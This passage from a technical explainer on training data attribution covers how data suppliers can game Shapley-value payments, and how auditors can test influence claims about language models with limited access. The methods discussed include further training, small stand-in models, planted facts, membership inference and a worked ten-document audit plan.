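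Duplicates can have the same effect. In the earlier example, the model can reproduce a song from either of two copies, and each copy scores 1/4. If the copies come from different suppliers and one of them submits another copy under a second name, each of the three copies scores 1/8. The dishonest supplier's total stays the same, while the honest one loses half of its score and a third of its share of the pool.

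Burnat and Davidson propose scoring clusters of items instead of accounts. The developer first groups identical or nearly identical items, using file hashes, a similarity measure or records of where the items came from. It then keeps a standard version of each cluster, computes Shapley values for the clusters, and divides each cluster's payment among the accounts that contributed to it.

They tested this in a simulated market with eight suppliers who each had 60 examples. The table shows a dishonest supplier's payment as a multiple of what it would have received if it had been honest.

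| What the supplier did | Shapley values for accounts | Shapley values for clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted duplicates under several names | 1.74 | 0.96 |
| Divided its data among three accounts | 1.60 | 1.61 |

Clustering removed the gain from duplicates but did not reduce the gain from plain splitting, because the examples in the three accounts do not resemble one another. Only a version that was given the owner of each account brought the figure for splitting down to 1.00.

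The developer also has to decide how similar two items must be to count as one. A threshold that is too loose merges the work of independent suppliers. At the loosest setting in the simulation, splitting became even more profitable, at 1.84 times the honest payment. No single threshold suits all data. For one set of images, a threshold of 0.90 or higher worked well, while for news articles it had to be 0.90 or lower to catch the near-duplicates.

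Similarity can't establish ownership either. As Burnat and Davidson point out, one supplier with two accounts looks the same to the developer as two independent suppliers with identical data. If the developer divides a cluster's payment equally among accounts, a supplier can get a larger share by opening more accounts. In music this could easily cause disputes, since a loose similarity threshold might treat a cover version as a copy of the original recording.

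### Why the interactive protocol accepts these scores

The interactive protocol takes the training set and the recipe as given, and checks only how well the scores predict the function f defined by that set and recipe. When A splits its data between two accounts, the list x gets another entry, which changes f. The three scores of 1/8 are then the best possible scores for the new f, so their gap is zero and the Verifier is right to accept them. The Verifier is likewise right to accept the scores for the three copies of the song.

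Altered examples are less clear-cut. If they really affect retrained models more strongly, their higher scores are correct and should pass. If a particular formula only overstates their influence, the scores predict badly, and the Verifier will reject them once the errors exceed the tolerance. A proof of computation would accept the scores in both cases. Wang, Deng and colleagues measured payments, not the effect of retraining without the altered examples, so their results don't show which case is more common.

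The protocol protects against a developer who changes only the final model, because the Verifier trains its own models with the agreed recipe. But a developer who writes the recipe may be able to choose one that favours certain suppliers, and the Verifier would then train its models with the same bias.

The parties therefore have to deal with these problems before starting the protocol. They can make deduplication part of the recipe and let each entry of x stand for a cluster. This also ensures that the developer trains on the deduplicated data. Otherwise, as Burnat and Davidson note, duplicates can still affect the final model even if they no longer affect the payments. To prevent splitting, the developer needs evidence of who owns each account, such as identity checks or licence records.

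## Checks for an auditor who can train nothing from scratch

Most auditors of a large language model cannot repeat even one pretraining run, let alone the hundreds of runs in the interactive protocol. Depending on what the developer shares, they may still be able to train the finished model a little further, train much smaller models, search the training data or query the model. These checks can refute some influence claims and make others more plausible. But none of them recreates the model that would have existed without the disputed documents, so a claim that passes them all can still be false.

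An auditor who can't train a model from scratch can often still repeat its fine-tuning with and without the disputed data, because fine-tuning takes much less computation. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) present a free software library for attribution and try it on such a case. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 130 million tokens (word fragments) and estimated how much each token had improved the model's answers on a biosecurity test. Then they repeated the fine-tuning without the 10 per cent of tokens that scored highest. The loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10 per cent. Auditors need other methods for documents used in pretraining.

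### With the final model and the training data

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, consider an auditor who has the finished model and its training data but cannot rerun the training and has no checkpoints from it. Because this auditor can't find out how the model would have turned out without a given example, Wei and colleagues instead ask how sensitive the finished model is to that example now.

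1. Start from the final weights and train a little further on all of the data.
2. Start from the final weights again and train for equally long on all of the data except the example.
3. Measure the behaviour of both models, and subtract the result with the example from the result without it.
4. Repeat this with many random orders of the data and average the differences.

The run on all of the data is necessary because most models have not fully converged, so further training changes them even with nothing removed. Suppose the loss on a test question is 2.00 at the start, 1.90 after further training on everything, and 1.93 after further training without the example. Leaving the example out raises the loss by 0.03, from 1.90 to 1.93. An auditor who compared 1.93 with the starting loss of 2.00 would wrongly conclude that the model is better off without the example.

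Wei and colleagues tried this on four tabular datasets, on CIFAR-10, and on sentences from film reviews, which a BERT model had learned to classify as positive or negative. For each dataset, they left out 50 or 100 training examples, one at a time, and averaged over 100 random orders. For BERT, each of the 5,000 runs took about 12 minutes on a graphics processor, or about 1,000 hours in total. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first 10 or 20 orders, so an auditor could stop at 20 orders and spend about four hours per example instead of twenty.

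Gradient-based scores take much less compute, and Wei and colleagues show that many of them approximate this procedure. If the further training is short, the simplest approximation is the product of two gradients, one for the test question and one for the training example. Accounting for the curvature of the loss gives influence functions. This derivation assumes only that the further training barely changes the weights, whereas the usual one requires the model to be at a minimum of its loss.

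On the tabular data, the gradient product often matched the measured sensitivities well at first, but less well as further training went on. Influence functions were more stable but never as close as the gradient product at its best. Every approximation did considerably worse for CIFAR-10 and BERT. BERT is the only language model in the study, so there is little reason to trust gradient scores as a substitute for further training on a much larger model.

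Wei and colleagues also compared the gradient scores with leave-one-out retraining from scratch on two small regression datasets, and found almost no correlation. Sensitivity and contribution can evidently differ greatly, even in a small network.

A model may have nothing left to learn from a document. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* gives a formula for this effect. If the model already assigns probability p to a token, the gradient of the usual training loss is 1 − p times the gradient of the log-odds. At p = 0.99, that factor is only 0.01. Further training on a memorized document may therefore hardly change the model, even if that document was its only source for a fact.

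The opposite error is also possible. Wei and colleagues note that one can apply further training to new data too, so a model can be sensitive to a document it has never seen. Measured sensitivity therefore can't confirm or rule out that a document contributed to the behaviour. The test can still refute a claim about the finished model, for example that it reacts more strongly to one document than to another.

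Among the film reviews, the same two of the 50 training sentences had the most influence on almost every test sentence. A document may score high because the model is sensitive to it in general, so the auditor should also measure its effect on unrelated questions.

Auditors of large models can use shortcuts. Li and colleagues, who weight groups of parameters to improve attribution, tested their scores on Llama-3-8B by training it for one more step on the top-ranked text and measuring how the probability of the disputed output changed. They assumed that the texts had been in the model's pretraining data. This weakens the test as evidence, because it would have run just as well on texts that had not been in that data. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) starts from the disputed output instead. It tunes one copy of the model towards that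 output and another away from it, then looks for training texts whose loss differs between the two copies. This avoids computing a gradient for every training text, which makes the method attractive for searching a large corpus.

An auditor can use better methods if the developer shares more of the training run. Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, using 400 retrained models to compute the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

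| Method | What it needs besides the data | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | the complete training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | several checkpoints | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC, a form of influence functions | the final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar, influence functions with compressed gradients | the final model | 0.18 |

Outsiders have only the final checkpoint of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, so they can use the two best methods only on their own fine-tuning runs.

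### With the training data but not the model

If the developer shares the data but not the weights, the auditor can train a much smaller model on all or a sample of the data and study that model. This is useful only if a change in the data affects both models similarly.

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether small language models can stand in for large ones. They trained models of several sizes on ten datasets and compared their losses on six test sets. The losses of models with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less computation, closely tracked those of models with 760 million parameters. The smallest models, trained with 370 times less computation, did so on four of the test sets but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two collections of factual questions. On some tests the losses moved together even though the small models answered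 no better than chance. An auditor should therefore measure the probability a small model assigns to the disputed answer, even if the model never produces that answer.

The ten datasets differed from one another far more than a corpus differs from the same corpus without ten of its documents. Agreement was also weaker on individual SQuAD questions than the averages suggest. Khaddaj and colleagues used only image models to test whether attribution scores themselves carry over. On ImageNet, scores from stand-ins up to 1,000 times smaller had an LDS of at least 0.19 for the large model, close to the best value of 0.21, but even that best value is low.

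*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* looks at which stand-in models work when the auditor has to guess the hidden model's design. It computes TRAK scores on each stand-in and tests them against retrained copies of the hidden model.

| Target | Stand-in | Parameters relative to target | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 (photographs) | same design | 100% | 0.32 |
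| | smaller ResNet-9 | 25% | 0.28 |
| | TinyResNet | 1.5% | 0.21 |
| | simple convolutional network | 5.5% | 0.14 |
| | ResNet-18 | 231% | 0.10 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | same design | 100% | 0.46 |
| | 3 layers | about 50% | 0.45 |
| | 9 layers | 149% | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 | same design | 100% | 0.17 |
| | DistilGPT2 | 66% | 0.16 |
| | GPT-2 design trained on short stories | 3% | 0.10 |

The paper concludes that a stand-in of any size works if its architecture is from the same family as the target's. That is roughly right, but the nine-layer music model lost over a third of the score even though it belongs to the same family. Training the stand-ins to imitate the target's outputs made almost no difference, so access to those outputs does not make up for a wrong guess about the target's architecture.

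In the same paper, scores computed on a GPT-2 model before fine-tuning predicted the effects of the fine-tuning data slightly better than scores from the fine-tuned model (0.18 against 0.16). The model that had not been fine-tuned had never trained on this data, so informative scores are not evidence that the model they come from learned from the documents.

The auditor can test counterfactuals directly on small stand-in models by training them with and without the disputed documents. If the documents make no difference to any of the stand-ins, that counts against a claim about the data and recipe in general. It doesn't refute a claim about the large model, which may learn from passages that have no effect on small ones. Quirke and colleagues note that many behaviours of interest only emerge in large models. If the documents do affect the stand-ins, the claim becomes more plausible, but the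 large model might have behaved the same way without them.

### With a planted fact whose source is known

An auditor can also test the claimant's method instead of the claim. The auditor invents a fact, writes documents that state it, and fine-tunes a model on them along with other text. If the model can then answer questions about the fact, the invented documents must be the source, and a good attribution method should rank them at the top. A common measure is recall at k, the share of the source documents among the k highest-ranked ones. Quirke and colleagues provide a set of synthetic facts and a test of this kind in the Bergson library, for use with models that nobody can retrain many times.

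Simple text search is often hard to beat in such tests, because the documents that state a fact tend to share words with the question. Jiao and colleagues removed this advantage by changing names in the training documents, for example from Microsoft to Google, so that the model learned a false fact. The table shows recall at 50 for three gradient methods and two simple baselines. The baselines are BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, and representation similarity, which compares the model's internal activations for two texts.

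| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| Representation similarity | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Gradient product | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 |
| Gradient similarity (cosine) | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| LESS, which adjusts gradients for the optimiser | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 |

Attribution clearly beat word search on the two smaller models. On the largest model, the best gradient method matched representation similarity, and the plain gradient product did worse than BM25, a word-search method.

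The ranking of methods changed again in the benchmark's other tasks. One task was to find a few unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. On the 8-billion-parameter model, representation similarity did this with a nearly perfect average precision of 0.989, but its score fell to 0.585 after Jiao and colleagues added safe refusals that resembled the unsafe examples in style. The gradient methods' scores also fell, from 0.37–0.63 to 0.23–0.44, while WildGuard, a classifier built to recognise unsafe text, stayed above 0.8. For choosing pretraining data, gradient similarity took about 11 times as much computation as BM25 and led to the same average accuracy at the later of two training stages.

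Benchmarks differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why a method succeeds on one and fails on another. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* presents a benchmark from October 2026 that changes one property of the training data at a time. It uses a model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on made-up facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. The benchmark varies how many documents state each fact and whether the data also contains distractors, which are documents that imitate the wording of the test question but contain nothing about the answer.

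The gradient methods got much worse with repetition. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. With distractors, TRAK found almost nothing. BM25 did well throughout because the invented names were distinctive. Representation similarity was weak throughout, although it had been among the best methods in the tests by Jiao and colleagues. An auditor therefore has to plant facts that resemble the disputed behaviour, with about as many source documents and distractors as in the real data.

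Much of the failure occurred because only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and the usual score averages over all of them. In one test, the gradient product had a recall of 0.01. Scoring only the ten strongest tokens in each document raised it to 0.30, replacing the usual loss with log-odds alone raised it to 0.35, and making both changes raised it to 1.00.

The paper also argues that a method which agrees better with retraining does not necessarily retrieve better, because randomness in training makes retraining results an unreliable target. Redundancy is another reason. If fifty documents teach the same fact, their leave-one-out scores may all be close to zero, since removing one leaves forty-nine others, but a retrieval test counts all fifty as correct answers. A method can therefore score well on the test by finding documents that state the fact, whether or not the model needed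 them.

In practice the two can still improve together. A separate benchmark measured how much factual accuracy a model lost when it was retrained without the highest-ranked documents. For TRAK, switching to log-odds increased that loss from 8 to 40 per cent, so the documents it now ranked highest mattered much more.

Some systems that look inside the model still rely heavily on text similarity. *DataDignity* (2026) tests ways to find the source document for a model's answer. One method combines the model's activations with an ordinary text-embedding search, and about 96 per cent of its small gain comes from the text search. A scorer trained on the model's internal states did much better, beating the best baseline by 17 to 27 percentage points on reworded prompts for the four larger models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model with built-in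 attribution that retrieves similar training passages, and calls this a proxy for influence, not a causal account.

A planted fact can discredit a method that fails to find it, but finding it doesn't confirm the method's ranking of real documents, whose true influence nobody knows. Checking the ranking against a second method doesn't help much either. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* compares 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models and finds little agreement between different kinds of method (those that use gradients, internal activations, text embeddings or shared words). An auditor's ranking may therefore differ from the developer's only because they used different kinds of method.

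### With the model's outputs only

An auditor who can only query the model can at most try to find out whether the developer trained on a document. As with a certified training record, an influence claim would be refuted if the document was absent, but not proved if it was present. The model's outputs provide only statistical evidence of whether the document was in the training data.

Membership tests use the fact that models tend to assign a lower loss to text they have trained on. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied a strong version in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. In this version, the tester trains many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and checks which group the target model's loss resembles. The team trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They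 measured success by AUC, the probability that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A test that used 128 reference models per target never reached an AUC of 0.7 under ordinary training conditions, and its AUC for the largest model was 0.553. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. An auditor who can't train reference models has to use weaker tests, which often do no better than guessing.

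Suppose a test has an AUC of 0.7, and the scores of texts inside and outside the training data follow bell curves of equal width. If the auditor sets the threshold so that the test wrongly flags only 1 per cent of texts outside the data, it will recognise about 6 per cent of those inside. Assuming independent errors, the test would then have a 56 per cent chance of missing all ten documents even if the developer had trained on every one. A negative result is therefore very weak evidence that the developer didn't train on them.

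Positive results from membership inference attacks are also unreliable, because nobody knows the true rate of false positives. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) explains why. An auditor would have to show that the result would be unlikely if the developer had not used the document. That requires models trained the same way but without the document, and the auditor can't do the retraining needed to produce them.

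An auditor who can't retrain the model usually tests the method on texts that are certainly not in the training data, often because they were written after the model was trained. But these texts also differ from the training data in other ways, such as the events they mention. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramer examined eight published test sets and found that methods that don't use the model at all can outperform the membership tests on them. High scores on these sets may therefore reflect when a text was written rather than whether the model trained on it.

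Membership inference tests also frequently flag examples that resemble the training data but were not in it, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) showed in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. They describe an auditor who presents such a test in court, and a developer who discredits it by showing how often it is wrong about similar data. This objection would be hard to answer in music or news, where many works resemble one another.

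People can also cause errors on purpose. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) considers an honest developer who trains on text from the internet. A disgruntled author could plant text there that makes the test wrongly report that the developer used a work, then bring a baseless lawsuit. Planted text can also make the test miss works that the developer did use.

*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a way to limit the share of false identifications in a set of flagged texts. That would help a publisher with thousands of articles. It is much less useful in a dispute over one document, because a low error rate for the set doesn't show whether that document is one of the errors.

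Zhang and colleagues recommend three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem. One is a canary, a random text that the owner plants in advance. Suppose a supplier generates 1,000 random sentences of the same form, plants one of them in its catalogue, and keeps the other 999 secret. If the model never trained on the planted sentence, the probability that it assigns that sentence the lowest loss of all 1,000 is exactly one in 1,000. The supplier can calculate this without retraining a model. Watermarks in the training data work on a similar principle and also require preparation. An owner who prepared neither can try to make the model reproduce a long passage word for word.

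### A worked plan for a claim about ten documents

Suppose a language model with 8 billion parameters repeatedly names the wrong person as a company's founder. The developer says ten web pages in the pretraining data caused this and blames the site that published them. The auditor has the final weights, can search the training data, and has enough compute for several hundred short training runs.

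1. **Fix the claim.** The developer commits to the ten pages and to a measure of the behaviour, such as the log-odds of the wrong name. It also states what "caused" means, for example that the model would have preferred the right name without these pages. Only then does the auditor write the test questions, in many different wordings, and add unrelated questions as controls.

2. **Search the training data.** If a page is missing, the claim is false for that page. The auditor then looks for other pages that name the same wrong founder, using word search and text embeddings to catch paraphrases. If there are 400 of them, the ten pages were probably not necessary. If there are none, the claim is more plausible, although the model could also have made the mistake by confusing two companies.

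3. **Test the methods on a planted fact.** The auditor writes ten pages about an invented company, fine-tunes a copy of the model on them together with several thousand ordinary pages, and confirms that the copy has learned the invented founder's name. The developer's scoring method should then rank the ten invented pages near the top. This is easier than the real case because the copy saw the pages at the very end of its training. A method that finds only two of the ten therefore deserves little trust, while one that finds all ten might still fail on pages from early in pretraining.

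4. **Measure the sensitivity of the finished model.** The auditor trains the original model a little further on ordinary data plus the ten pages, and does the same with 19 control sets of ten pages about the same company that do not name the wrong founder. With 20 random orders for each set, this takes 400 runs. At the 12 minutes that Wei and colleagues needed for BERT, that would be 80 hours, but an 8-billion-parameter model takes longer. If the disputed pages were no different from the controls, they would have a 5 per cent chance of raising the log-odds most. Wei and colleagues tested only single examples, so the auditor should first try the procedure on the group of planted pages.

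5. **Repeat this with new pages.** The auditor writes ten more pages that name the wrong founder and that the model cannot have seen. If they raise the log-odds as much as the disputed pages do, the reaction shows only what the pages say, not that the model learned it from them. A weaker reaction to the disputed pages would be consistent with the model having already learned them, but they may also just be less clearly written.

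6. **Train stand-ins.** The auditor trains 20 pairs of models with 57 million parameters and a similar architecture on a sample of the data, one of each pair with the ten pages and one without. At the customary 20 tokens per parameter, each needs about 1.1 billion tokens. If the large model trained on 10 trillion, the ten pages make up a share of the sample nearly 9,000 times as large as in the original data. This greatly favours the developer's claim. If the pages still have no effect, although the planted pages do have one in the same kind of model, the claim is in serious trouble.

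| Finding | What the auditor can report |
|---|---|
| A page was not in the training data | The claim is false for that page |
| Hundreds of other pages name the same wrong founder | The ten pages were probably not necessary |
| The method misses the planted pages | The developer's scores are not good evidence |
| The disputed pages have no more effect than the controls, but the planted pages do | The sensitivity test does not support the claim |
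| The pages pass every check | The claim is plausible, but the model might have given the wrong name without them |

If the pages pass every check, the developer may be able to provide stronger evidence without repeating the whole pretraining run. If it saved a checkpoint from before any of the ten pages appeared in training, it can resume training from there without them and test whether the model still names the wrong founder. The auditor can then spot-check short segments of that run. The later the pages first appeared, the less computation this takes. If they first appeared in the last tenth of training, the developer has to repeat only that tenth.
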